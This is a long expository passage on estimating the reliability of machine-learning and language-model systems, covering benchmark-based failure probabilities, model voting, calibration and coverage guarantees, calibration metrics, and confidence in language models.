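Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, all since superseded, on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. They had no record of real use, so they weighted the benchmarks by size, which gave coding 15 per cent of the weight and reading 85 per cent. They report that the models' expected probabilities of success on the next task ranged from about 0.80 to 0.87, with Sonnet 4.5 first and GPT-4o second. At those rates, the chance of completing ten tasks in a row is about 11 to 25 per cent.

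The ranking does not fit the accuracies in the same paper. GPT-4o scored 0.91 on one reading benchmark but 0.55 on the other. Applying the paper's weights to its four scores gives about 0.68 overall, the lowest of the four models. Either the scores or the later results must contain a mistake.

If the printed scores are right, they show why the profile matters. GPT-4o succeeds on about 87 per cent of reading tasks when the harder benchmark makes up 10 per cent of them, but on only about 59 per cent when it makes up 90 per cent. The same change lowers Sonnet 4.5's success rate only from about 89 to 85 per cent, because Sonnet 4.5 does almost equally well on both benchmarks.

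A simulation with a known success probability of 0.586 compared HIP-LLM with simpler methods. With 1,900 simulated tasks and the correct profile, HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged from 0.574 to 0.582. A standard Bayesian calculation that used a uniform prior and treated each subdomain separately gave 0.578. With ten times as many tasks, two of the printed ranges for HIP-LLM's medians lie outside its own 90 per cent intervals, which cannot be right. The simulation therefore gives no reason to think HIP-LLM is more accurate than the simpler calculation, but HIP-LLM has the advantage of showing how much the answer depends on the prior.

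### Fresh sessions and agents with memory

The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that success on one task does not affect success on the next. This is plausible when every task begins in a new session, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues sent each benchmark question as a separate request with no history. But an agent that keeps its files and conversations may misunderstand a project during the first task and repeat the mistake in the next nine. Failures then cluster, and *p*ⁿ no longer gives the probability that every task succeeds.

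Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues examined memory by asking a model 299 reading questions in one continuous session, by the end of which it was carrying about 201 kilobytes of earlier conversation. They then repeated their analysis with the success rate on that benchmark raised from 0.915 to 0.940 and to 0.945, and the overall estimates rose smoothly. This tests the effect of a different success rate but not of clustered failures, because the calculation still treats the tasks as independent. They exclude agents with memory from the method's scope and suggest extending it with older software models in which each outcome can depend on the one before.

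### Does a vote among models help?

Developers often combine several language models in the hope that one will correct another's mistakes. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses HIP-LLM's intervals to assess whether this works. Its example is a system that reads a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website and returns the hazard statements listed there. The researchers gave each of three models saved copies of the pages for nine substances, ten times per page. Server errors eliminated three of the 270 calls. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the listed statements.

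No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. On the seven substances with several statements, GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed on 7 of 69 calls and Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed on 30 of 70. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that substances with several statements would make up 80 per cent of operational demands. The table gives the resulting intervals for the pfd, first counting each call as a separate demand and then counting each substance as one demand.

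| System | Pfd, counting calls | Pfd, counting substances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0005–0.0361 | 0.0038–0.3351 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.0822–0.1263 | 0.1187–0.4177 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.3390–0.3769 | 0.3265–0.5636 |
| Majority vote, calculated | 0.0357–0.0620 | 0.0484–0.4066 |

Each interval for a single model shows how that model's average pfd varies across the set of priors. It does not include the uncertainty from a small sample, so it is not a confidence interval.

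The vote fails on far fewer calls than either of the two weaker models, but no fewer than GPT-5-mini alone. On substances with several statements, Gemini fails on about 10 per cent of calls and Qwen on about 43 per cent. If they fail independently, both are wrong on about 4.3 per cent of these demands and can outvote GPT-5-mini. That alone adds about 0.035 to the pfd. This calculation is slightly pessimistic because it counts the vote as failed whenever two models are wrong. The real system votes on each statement separately, so two models can omit different statements without making the vote fail.

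The program that counts the votes can also fail. If it fails with probability *v*, and Φ is the probability that at least two models fail, the system's pfd is

*v* + (1 − *v*)Φ.

Adding models can reduce Φ but cannot bring the pfd below *v*. The table assumes that *v* is 0.001. If *v* were 0.05, the voting system's interval would rise to 0.0830–0.1080, and voting would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone.

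Models may also fail for a shared reason, such as a misleading prompt. Tunctürk and colleagues assume that a fraction of the best model's failures have a cause that makes all three models fail together. Increasing this fraction from zero to one raises the upper end of the interval only from 0.0620 to 0.0723, largely because the best model hardly ever fails and so has few failures to share. A cause that affected only Gemini and Qwen would have a larger effect. If Qwen were wrong every time Gemini was, the two would fail together on 10 per cent of the substances with several statements instead of 4.3 per cent, and the system's pfd would be about 0.08.

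Tunctürk and colleagues analysed the outcomes of the votes directly and obtained an interval of 0.0120–0.0499. Only one of 90 votes failed. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the remaining two models had to agree, but Qwen had left out a statement. The calculation had not allowed for a missing model.

However, ten calls about acetone give little evidence about methanol. Gemini and Qwen ran at temperature zero, which makes a model's answers vary little between calls. All seven of Gemini's failures came from one substance, and Qwen's thirty came from three substances on which it failed every time. The evidence is therefore closer to nine demands than to 270. Even nine randomly chosen demands without a failure would show, with 99 per cent confidence, only that the pfd is below 0.40, and these substances were not chosen at random. When substances were counted instead of calls, the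 intervals for GPT-5-mini and the vote overlapped almost completely, so the study does not show which is more reliable.

### The judgements behind the numbers

A benchmark score predicts future performance only under assumptions that usually go unstated. The methods above require an assessor to state these assumptions and let others change them. This is an improvement, particularly for models like GPT-4o, whose success rate appears to vary a lot between subjects, but the predictions still depend on the assumptions being right.

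Deciding what counts as a failure is difficult because language models have no complete specification. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compared two rules for scoring Sonnet 4.5 on 257 programming tasks. It succeeded on 47.1 per cent when only the first attempt counted, and on 49.4 per cent when one success in three attempts was enough. The more generous rule suits a programmer who can run tests and discard bad attempts, but not a system that acts on the first answer. In the chemical study, an unnecessary hazard statement would have counted the same as a missing one, but every failed answer from Gemini and Qwen left out at least one hazard.

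None of the studies of language models used a profile estimated from real use. Tunctürk and colleagues chose their own profile and sorted the substances by the number of hazard statements in the official record. A deployed system could not sort its demands that way, because that number is part of the answer it has to find, so they suggest sorting by something known in advance, such as the size of the molecule. When they let the share of single-statement substances vary between 5 and 35 per cent, the voting system's interval widened from 0.026 to 0.038.

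Even specialists can easily get priors wrong. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe an assessor who expects a reliability between 0.8 and 0.9. They translate this belief into ranges for the prior's parameters, but those ranges also allow a prior with a mean of 0.67. Priors can matter most where there is least evidence. In the chemical study, none of the three models failed on substances with one statement, yet the upper ends of their intervals for those substances were 0.076, 0.115 and 0.137. The intervals differed because the shared prior carried over each model's failures on the other substances.

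This carrying over is reasonable if the two kinds of substance are difficult for similar reasons, and misleading otherwise. An assessor with enough representative tests of each kind of task can avoid it by estimating each failure rate separately and weighting the results by the profile. Other people can check this calculation by hand.

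## What must a dependable uncertainty estimate promise?

A long enough record of successes and failures can contradict a claimed probability of failure on demand, but a single outcome can contradict an uncertainty estimate only if the estimate is 0 or 1. If the stop-sign recogniser gives an output a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, and the output is wrong, 2 per cent may still have been a good estimate. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that nobody can measure the probability of an individual event directly, because the event is not repeated. An estimate can be right or wrong only over a class of cases that somebody has to choose.

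### Which cases should count?

Suppose a camera takes an image at dusk, in fog, eighty metres from a junction. A developer could estimate the chance of an error on it from the error rate for all images, for all foggy images, or for foggy images taken at dusk at that distance. These rates will probably differ. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between them the reference class problem. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) illustrates it with the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. An insurer can compare Sam with people of the same age, sex and smoking habits, but the answer depends on which characteristics it chooses. As it adds more characteristics, fewer people match, until only Sam is left.

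Dawid doubts that the probability would settle at a "deep" risk as more detail was taken into account. With enough information about a coin and the thumb that tosses it, the probability of heads might become 0 or 1. A recogniser with fixed parameters is already close to this extreme, since it always gives the same output for the same image.

He therefore also considers a test that starts from the forecasts and compares them with outcomes, which does not require "true probabilities" to exist. A weather forecaster may announce any probabilities of rain, but if people are to trust those probabilities, they should bear some relation to when it actually rains.

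*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that a frequency in a group does not by itself give a probability for any member of it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this is not a real problem because one can choose a prediction method that promises calibration on the sets of interest. That answer is probably good enough for a safety engineer, who has to limit the rate of missed signs over many journeys. But the engineer still has to choose those sets, and the choice depends on what the vehicle can detect. For example, once it detects fog, the error rate over all weather is no longer a sensible estimate.

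### Calibration overall and within groups

Let *u*(*X*) be the uncertainty estimate for an input *X*. It is calibrated if, among the inputs that receive the value *a*, a fraction *a* of the outputs are wrong:

P(output wrong | *u*(*X*) = *a*) = *a*, for every value *a* that the estimate takes.

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) prove in *Distribution-free binary classification* that every calibrated estimate sorts the inputs into groups and gives each input the error rate of its group. Any grouping produces a calibrated estimate. A perfectly calibrated estimate can therefore give the exact error probability of each input, if every input forms its own group, or the overall error rate for every input, if they all belong to one group.

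Suppose fog affects 2 per cent of images, and the recogniser is wrong on 10 per cent of these and on 0.1 per cent of the rest. Its overall error rate is

0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.298%.

An estimate of 0.298 per cent for every image is therefore calibrated, but it understates the risk about 34-fold in fog and overstates it about threefold in other weather. Two-thirds of all errors occur in fog, but a controller that receives the same estimate for every image cannot use it to decide when to slow down.

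The obvious remedy is to require calibration within groups. For a group *S*, such as the foggy images, this means

P(output wrong | *u*(*X*) = *a* and *X* is in *S*) = *a*.

The constant estimate fails this requirement, whereas an estimate of 10 per cent in fog and 0.1 per cent elsewhere meets it. However, the 10 per cent may be an average. If half of the foggy images were taken at night, and the recogniser is wrong on 19 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the other foggy images, the estimate understates the risk on foggy nights by almost half.

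*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration within every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, so the collection could include fog, night, wet lenses and all their combinations. The algorithm starts with any estimate and searches for a group and a stated value at which the estimate disagrees with the data. It corrects the estimate there and repeats until it finds no more disagreements. The method's original purpose was to protect groups of people from unfair predictions, for example about loan repayment.

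The collection cannot include every possible group, because one such group consists of exactly the images that the recogniser gets wrong, and calibration on that group would require an estimate of 100 per cent. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives an 80 per cent chance of rain for each of ten days a year ahead. It rains on eight of them, so the forecast was too high for the two dry days, but nobody could have identified those days in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore restrict the collection to groups that a simple calculation can identify from the available data.

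They also show how many labelled examples are enough. If the collection contains *K* groups, each with at least a share γ of all cases, and the estimate may be off by τ, the number is proportional to

log *K* / (τ^5.5 γ^1.5).

Adding more groups of the same size only slightly increases the number of examples required, because *K* appears only in a logarithm. Halving the smallest group's share multiplies that number by about 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. A tolerance of one percentage point may be acceptable for loans, but it is useless for an error rate of 0.1 per cent. With a tolerance of 0.001, the factor τ^−5.5 alone exceeds 10¹⁶. Far fewer examples might be enough in practice, but the theorem's guarantee is of little use to a safety engineer.

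### Upper bounds at a stated confidence

Calibration treats an estimate that is too high and one that is too low as equally wrong. For safety, a developer can instead divide the inputs into a few regions and calculate an upper bound on the error rate in each. If *p*ᵦ is the true error rate in region *b*, and *U*ᵦ is the bound calculated from a calibration set (labelled data that the developer did not use in training), the guarantee is

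P(*p*ᵦ ≤ *U*ᵦ in every region *b*) ≥ 1 − α.

As in a test without failures, the bound limits the error rate, while the confidence level 1 − α applies to the procedure that produced the bound.

Gupta and colleagues give a formula for such bounds that assumes independent examples from the same distribution as in operation. Suppose there are *B* regions, and region *b* contains *N*ᵦ calibration examples with an observed error rate *r*ᵦ. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, the true error rate in every region differs from the observed one by at most

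√(2*r*ᵦ(1 − *r*ᵦ) ln(3*B*/α) / *N*ᵦ) + 3 ln(3*B*/α) / *N*ᵦ.

If 2,000 of 100,000 calibration images show fog, and the observed error rates equal the true ones, then the error rate is at most 13.4 per cent in fog and 0.16 per cent elsewhere, with 99 per cent confidence that both bounds hold. With 10,000 images, 200 of them foggy, the bound in fog would be about 27 per cent. Dividing the fog into smaller regions would have a similar effect, because each region would contain fewer images.

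### Coverage

Some methods output a set of possible answers instead of a probability. The coverage of such a prediction set is the probability that it contains the true answer. For the recogniser, the set could be "sign", "no sign" or both, and a set with both answers could serve as a warning. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, distinguish two guarantees. Marginal coverage requires

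P(true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

on average over all inputs. Conditional coverage requires the same at almost every individual input *x*:

P(true answer is in the set | *X* = *x*) ≥ 1 − α.

Their example is a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95 per cent of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Similarly, the recogniser's sets could exclude the true answer for every foggy image and still have 95 per cent marginal coverage, if their coverage in other weather was at least 97 per cent.

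Marginal coverage does limit the error rate in any group, which cannot exceed the overall error rate divided by the group's share of cases. In the fog example, the overall rate of 0.298 per cent and fog's 2 per cent share of cases alone imply that the error rate in fog is at most 14.9 per cent. To guarantee at most 5 per cent in any group of that size, the overall rate would have to be no more than 0.1 per cent. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that achieves marginal coverage, assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the calibration and operational cases carries no information.

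### Errors among accepted outputs

A vehicle's controller often needs only to decide whether to act on an output. Suppose it accepts an output when the estimate is no higher than a threshold *t* and otherwise slows the vehicle down. The selective error is the error rate among the outputs it accepts:

P(output wrong | *u*(*X*) ≤ *t*).

The controller can accept 98 per cent of outputs with a selective error of 0.1 per cent if its estimate separates fog from other weather. With the constant estimate, it must either reject all outputs or accept them all, with an error of 0.298 per cent. An estimate does not have to be calibrated to be useful here. Estimates of 50 per cent in fog and 20 per cent elsewhere would be badly wrong as probabilities, but they would separate the images just as well.

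*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) describes a factory that wants to automate as many inspections as possible while letting fewer than 1 in 10,000 products leave with a defect. The requirement has to specify whether it counts all products or only those that the model passes. If the model passes 1,000 of 10,000 products and one of them is defective, the defect rate is 1 in 10,000 among all products and 1 in 1,000 among those passed. Developers can also reduce the selective error (the error rate among accepted outputs) by accepting almost nothing, so it means little without the share of outputs accepted. If they try many thresholds on the same calibration set and keep the one with the best result, the error they measure will tend to be too low.

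The table compares the constant estimate with the two upper bounds calculated above, for the true error rates of 10 and 0.1 per cent.

| Requirement | 0.298% for every image | 13.4% in fog, 0.16% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated overall | Yes | No, both values are too high |
| Calibrated within fog and within other weather | No | No, both values are too high |
| No lower than the error rate in either region | No, too low in fog | Yes |
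| Selective error of at most 0.2% with a threshold of 1% | No, 0.298% | Yes, 0.1% |

The more useful of the two estimates for safety is therefore the one that is not calibrated.

### What no method can guarantee

Conditional coverage would avoid the choice of groups, but it is unattainable without assumptions about the distribution of the data. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that if a method guarantees conditional coverage for every distribution, its prediction intervals for numerical answers have infinite expected length at almost every input whose individual probability is zero. Photographs roughly fit this condition, since a camera hardly ever records the same image twice. The calibration set therefore contains no other case with the same input, and without assumptions, the distribution of answers at that input could differ from the distribution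 at any nearby input.

Barber and colleagues then relax the requirement to coverage within every group that makes up at least a share δ of cases. They prove that no method does essentially better than crudely reducing the overall error rate from α to αδ. For 95 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least 2 per cent of cases, this means using sets with 99.9 per cent overall coverage, which will usually be much larger than sets with 95 per cent coverage.

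*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) gives the corresponding result for yes-or-no events, such as an output being wrong. It considers methods that give an interval for each input's error probability, and requires only that the interval contain that probability for a share 1 − α of inputs on average. If a method guarantees this for every distribution, and no single input has positive probability, its intervals must also contain the outcome itself, coded 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − α.

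Every foggy image could have a 10 per cent chance of producing an error. Alternatively, a hidden rule could make one foggy image in ten always produce an error and the rest never produce one. If no image occurs twice, nobody can tell from the calibration data which case they are in. An interval for an image's error probability must contain 0 or 1 to be right in the second case, so the method's intervals must also contain 0 or 1 in the first.

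This makes the intervals very long. If every output had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, intervals with 95 per cent coverage would have an average length of at least 0.75. If the chance were 0.1 per cent, the average length would be at least 0.01, ten times the probability itself. More data would not lower these minimums. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about medians. Without assumptions, nobody can know the median for an individual input more accurately than the future outcome itself.

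Gupta and colleagues show that relying on the model's score instead of the full input does not remove the difficulty if the score can take any value in a range. They examine methods such as Platt scaling and temperature scaling, which correct a model's scores with a formula fitted to calibration data. These formulas map different scores to different values, so they never merge inputs with different scores into one group. They prove that such a method cannot guarantee calibration for every distribution, even with unlimited data. A guarantee that holds with 90 per cent probability must always allow an error of at least 0.2. Temperature scaling may still work well on a particular recogniser, but showing this requires tests or justified assumptions about the data.

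### What remains possible

Guarantees that require no assumptions about the distribution are possible for groups that a developer fixes in advance, if each group contains enough calibration data. The upper bounds for fog and other weather are an example. Gupta and colleagues show that developers can also form the groups from the model's scores. They use one part of the calibration set to divide the scores into bins with similar numbers of cases, and another part to measure the error rate in each bin. With more calibration data, these estimates approach the bins' true error rates.

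Barber and colleagues also allow groups to overlap. They calculate the interval each group needs and give each input the widest interval needed by any group it belongs to. The result's usefulness depends on how complex the collection of groups is. They measure this complexity by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way.

For example, an engineer might want coverage in every neighbourhood of similar images, meaning all images within some distance of a given one. In a space with *d* dimensions, the collection of all such neighbourhoods has a Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of *d* + 1. The colour photographs of 256 by 256 pixels described earlier have 196,608 dimensions. If pixel values are treated as continuous, the theorem of Barber and colleagues implies that a guarantee for every neighbourhood containing at least a minimum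 share of cases could be no better than the crude solution with up to about 98,000 labelled images. Some larger number of images would allow a better guarantee, and so would describing each image by a few features, such as visibility and distance.

The remaining option is to make assumptions. If the error probability changes gradually between similar inputs, nearby cases provide evidence about a new one. Barber gives the standard result that, under a simple smoothness assumption, the error of the best estimate shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/(2+*d*)) for *n* examples with *d* features. Halving this error takes 4,096 times as much data with ten features and 2¹⁹⁶⁶¹⁰ times as much with 196,608 pixel values, so the assumption is of no practical use for such an image unless somebody first reduces it to a few features.

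*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) still calls the limits on conditional coverage fundamental, while noting that many recent methods aim for more than marginal coverage.

### Six requirements

A system that acts on uncertainty estimates therefore needs them to come with the following:

1. A defined error event. Suppose one image in a hundred contains a stop sign, and the recogniser misses a tenth of the signs but never reports one that is not there. It fails on 10 per cent of signs, but only about 0.1 per cent of its "no sign" outputs are wrong. An estimate that is right for one of these events is wrong for the other by a factor of about a hundred.

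2. A stated scope. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, call for "dependable statistical statements" about uncertainty, and consider the quality of the input and its compliance with the scope as well as the fit of the model. Calibration images from German roads support no statement about French ones. Even in Germany, the overall error rate changes if fog becomes more common.

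3. A stated class of cases over which the number holds. Developers have to choose the class before they see the results, since some groups will look bad by chance. The system must also be able to recognise the class in operation, so "foggy images" is useful only if something on the vehicle detects fog.

4. A bound on the unsafe side. An estimate that is too high causes needless warnings, but one that is too low can suppress the warning before a missed sign. A statement that the estimate is within one percentage point of the truth is too weak when the error rate should be 0.1 per cent.

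5. A confidence level. The calibration set may happen to contain few of the difficult cases. The level must also apply to all the bounds together if the system uses all of them, since the chance that at least one is wrong grows with their number.

6. Enough discrimination to act on. "At most 100 per cent" is true of every output, and the constant estimate is calibrated, but neither helps a controller decide when to slow down. A developer should therefore report what share of outputs the system can accept at the error rate it needs.

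The last requirement conflicts with the confidence level when data are scarce. Smaller classes can separate safe from unsafe cases better, but their bounds are looser.

### Comparison with the framework of Sicking and colleagues

Sicking and colleagues, most of them from the Fraunhofer Institute IAIS and Volkswagen, set out a five-step process for choosing and testing an uncertainty estimator. Developers first state the estimator's purpose and the inputs on which it should work. They then turn each measurable requirement into an acceptance criterion with three parts: a description of the relevant data, a measure of quality and a threshold. The description states the class of cases the criterion covers. The ten categories of requirement include calibration, local calibration and the ability to solve downstream tasks, which is close to discrimination. Sicking and colleagues warn that a constant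 estimate can do well on calibration measured over a whole dataset, and they advise developers to check whether an estimator could meet the criteria without serving its purpose.

Several of the categories concern engineering, such as low computing requirements, simplicity and little loss of accuracy in the component itself. These matter in a vehicle, where an estimate that arrives too late is useless, but they do not affect whether the estimate is correct. Another category is attributing uncertainty to its source, which can help developers decide whether to collect more training data.

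Their view of scope is more demanding than the list above, because they usually expect the estimator to work on a wider range of inputs than the component, so that it can signal when an input is outside the component's scope. This is desirable, but a calibration set from within that scope cannot support a bound outside it. Tests on unfamiliar images can show that the estimates rise for those images, but not that they rise enough.

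The framework is weaker on safety margins and statistical confidence. Sicking and colleagues say that slightly overestimating uncertainty could provide a safety margin, but they do not require the estimate to be an upper bound. Their acceptance criteria also contain no confidence level, so a result from 20 images counts as much as the same result from 2,000. If an estimator gives an error rate of 10 per cent in fog and the true rate is 20 per cent, a test on 20 foggy images would still show two errors or fewer about one time in five, and the estimator would appear to meet its criterion.

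## How are uncertainty estimates checked, and how good are models' own?

A developer can check an uncertainty estimate by comparing it with actual outcomes on labelled data that was not used to produce the estimate. Researchers usually work with confidence, which is the stated probability that an output is right, or one minus the uncertainty.

### Two scores for confidence

The most common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, helped to make standard. The developer sorts the outputs into bins by confidence. In each bin, the calibration gap is the difference between the average confidence *c*ᵦ and the share of right outputs *a*ᵦ. If bin *b* holds *n*ᵦ of the *n* outputs, then

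ECE = the sum of (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |*a*ᵦ − *c*ᵦ| over all bins.

Suppose 1,000 outputs have a confidence of 0.9 and 870 are right, while another 1,000 have a confidence of 0.6 and 630 are right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.03 in both groups, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.03. The outputs at 0.9 are overconfident, with 130 errors instead of the expected 100, while those at 0.6 are underconfident, with 370 instead of 400. A vehicle that acts only on high-confidence outputs would rely only on the overconfident group, and the ECE does not show that such a group exists.

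The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, coded 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A wrong output costs 0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.36 at 0.6. The score in the example is 0.174, and it splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

- Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right outputs, here 0.75, and equals 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.
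- Resolution is the average squared distance of each group's success rate from the overall rate. Both groups lie 0.12 away, which gives 0.0144.
- Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, 0.03² = 0.0009. Despite the name, a lower value is better.

A recogniser that was right 75% of the time and attached 0.75 to every output would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its Brier score would be 0.1875, worse than the ideal score of 0. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so stating the true probability gives the best score on average. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that ECE is not a proper scoring rule.

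### Bins and chance

The measured ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If the developer in the example had used one bin for everything between 0.5 and 1, the average confidence and the share of right outputs would both have been 0.75, so the ECE would have been zero. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that binning can hide miscalibration of this kind but cannot add to it. In its experiments on photographs, the measured calibration error kept rising with the number of bins, so there was no obvious number at which to stop.

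Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each contains few outputs. ECE takes the absolute value of every gap, so chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated recogniser whose confidence is always close to 0.9 is tested on 1,500 outputs in 15 bins of 100, its ECE will average about 0.024, although its true calibration error is zero. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models and can lead a developer to choose the wrong correction method. Bins with equal numbers of outputs give more accurate results than bins of equal width.

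*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) adds that the bias depends on a model's accuracy, so comparing the ECE of two models is risky when one is much more accurate than the other. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive upper bounds on the bias and the number of bins that minimizes it. This helps with the choice of bins but doesn't make up for a small amount of data.

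### Why passing a test does not establish calibration

A statistical test can show whether an observed gap is larger than chance would explain. In the worked example, the gap at 0.9 is about 3.2 standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap at 0.6 is about 1.9 standard errors, so a calibrated recogniser could plausibly have produced it.

In *T-Cal*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022) give a test for miscalibration in models whose confidence can take any value. For each of several bin widths, the test calculates a squared calibration error, with the chance bias removed, and compares it with what a perfectly calibrated model would produce. It reports miscalibration if any result is too large. *T-Cal* also proves that no test can work unless the true success rate changes smoothly enough with confidence. Otherwise, errors could alternate in direction between such close confidence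 scores that no finite dataset would reveal them.

A test that finds no miscalibration may have had too little data, like the earlier test on 20 foggy images. Suppose a recogniser states a confidence of 0.99 for each of 100 images, but its true error rate is 3 per cent. A test that rejects a calibrated model at most 5 per cent of the time needs at least four errors to reject this one, so the recogniser will pass about 65 per cent of the time.

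To establish calibration, a developer has to show that miscalibration is below some limit. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) prove that this is impossible for ECE without assumptions about the data, unless the estimate takes a limited number of distinct values. They propose cutoff calibration error instead. For each interval of confidence, one adds the signed differences between outcome and confidence for the outputs in that interval, then divides the sum by the total number of outputs. The cutoff calibration error is the largest absolute result over all intervals. In the worked example it is 0.015, because the group at 0.9 has a gap of 0.03 and makes up half the outputs.

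Cutoff error suits decisions that depend on a threshold. If it is small, no other threshold on the same confidence would have led to much better decisions. An estimate that is close to a calibrated one doesn't guarantee this. Suppose three-quarters of a recogniser's outputs are right, and it assigns a confidence of 0.74 to every right output and 0.76 to every wrong one. Both values are within 0.01 of 0.75, which would be perfectly calibrated if assigned to every output. Yet a controller that acts on outputs with a confidence of at least 0.75 would act on all the wrong ones and none of the right ones.

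Rossellini and colleagues also bound the error of the measurement. With *n* independent outputs, the measured cutoff error is within (20 + √(2 ln(1/δ))) / √*n* of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. By this formula, measuring it to within 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 5.3 million labelled outputs. The constant of 20 is probably much larger than necessary, but a developer who wants a guarantee has to use it or prove that a smaller one works.

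### Temperature scaling and ensembles

An image classifier computes a score for each possible answer. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results to give probabilities that add up to 1. The largest probability is the model's confidence. With scores of 4 for "sign" and 0 for "no sign", the confidence is *e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + 1), or 0.98.

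In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on photographs of 100 kinds of object. The larger network was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for the old one. This is partly because a network that already classifies almost all its training images correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. Late in one network's training, its error on test images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while its probabilities got worse.

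Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number *T* before the softmax. The developer chooses the *T* that maximises the likelihood of the right answers in a separate set of labelled data. With *T* = 2, the confidence of 0.98 above becomes 0.88. The highest score stays the highest, so the answers do not change. The 110-layer network's ECE fell to 1.3 per cent, lower than with several more complicated corrections. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* reports that models corrected in this way are less calibrated than such figures suggest, because grouping predictions into bins hides some of the error.

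A single *T* also cannot raise confidence in daylight while lowering it in fog. For a recogniser with two possible answers, it cannot change how outputs rank by confidence. A controller that accepts the most confident 98 per cent of outputs will therefore accept the same ones, including the same errors, before and after the correction.

An ensemble can change that order. The developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and averages their probabilities, so disagreement between the networks lowers the confidence. Ovadia and colleagues compared ensembles of ten networks with temperature scaling and with dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network and averages over many runs. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five intensities. In a separate task of predicting clicks on advertisements, they replaced some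 of the input data with random values. The table gives the median ECE over the altered datasets, then the upper quartile.

| Task | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.127, 0.288 | 0.049, 0.180 | 0.034, 0.174 | 0.037, 0.110 |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 0.102, 0.164 | 0.072, 0.129 | 0.043, 0.109 | 0.032, 0.053 |
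| Advertisement clicks (Criteo) | 0.097, 0.135 | 0.113, 0.149 | 0.085, 0.116 | 0.100, 0.141 |

On photographs, the ensembles performed best under severe distortion, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. On the click data, the ensembles were no better calibrated than a plain network, and temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse. Low ECE on ordinary test data usually did not mean low ECE on altered data. These networks are now old, but the experiment still shows why a developer cannot assume a correction fitted in one set of conditions will work in another.

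### Three sources of confidence in a language model

A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of producing exactly that text. This differs from the probability that the answer is right, partly because many texts can express the same answer. For example, the model may divide probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", which mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, accounts for these shared meanings.

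A user can also ask the model how confident it is. According to earlier work reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), confidence stated in words is better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained to follow instructions. Stated confidence still tends to be too high, possibly because models imitate the way people express certainty.

The remaining source is agreement between repeated answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, so even a reader who doesn't know the real one can tell that at least two were wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a model can repeat a mistake. In the chemical study by Tunctürk and colleagues, Qwen failed on all ten calls for each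 of three substances.

### What post-training does to confidence

Developers pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then adjust it in post-training with example answers, human preferences or rewards for correct results. Pretraining favours accurate probabilities because it uses a proper scoring rule, but a reward for right answers does not. If answer A is right 60 per cent of the time and answer B 40 per cent, a model gets the highest average reward by always answering A. Its token probability for A then approaches 1, although A is right only 60 per cent of the time.

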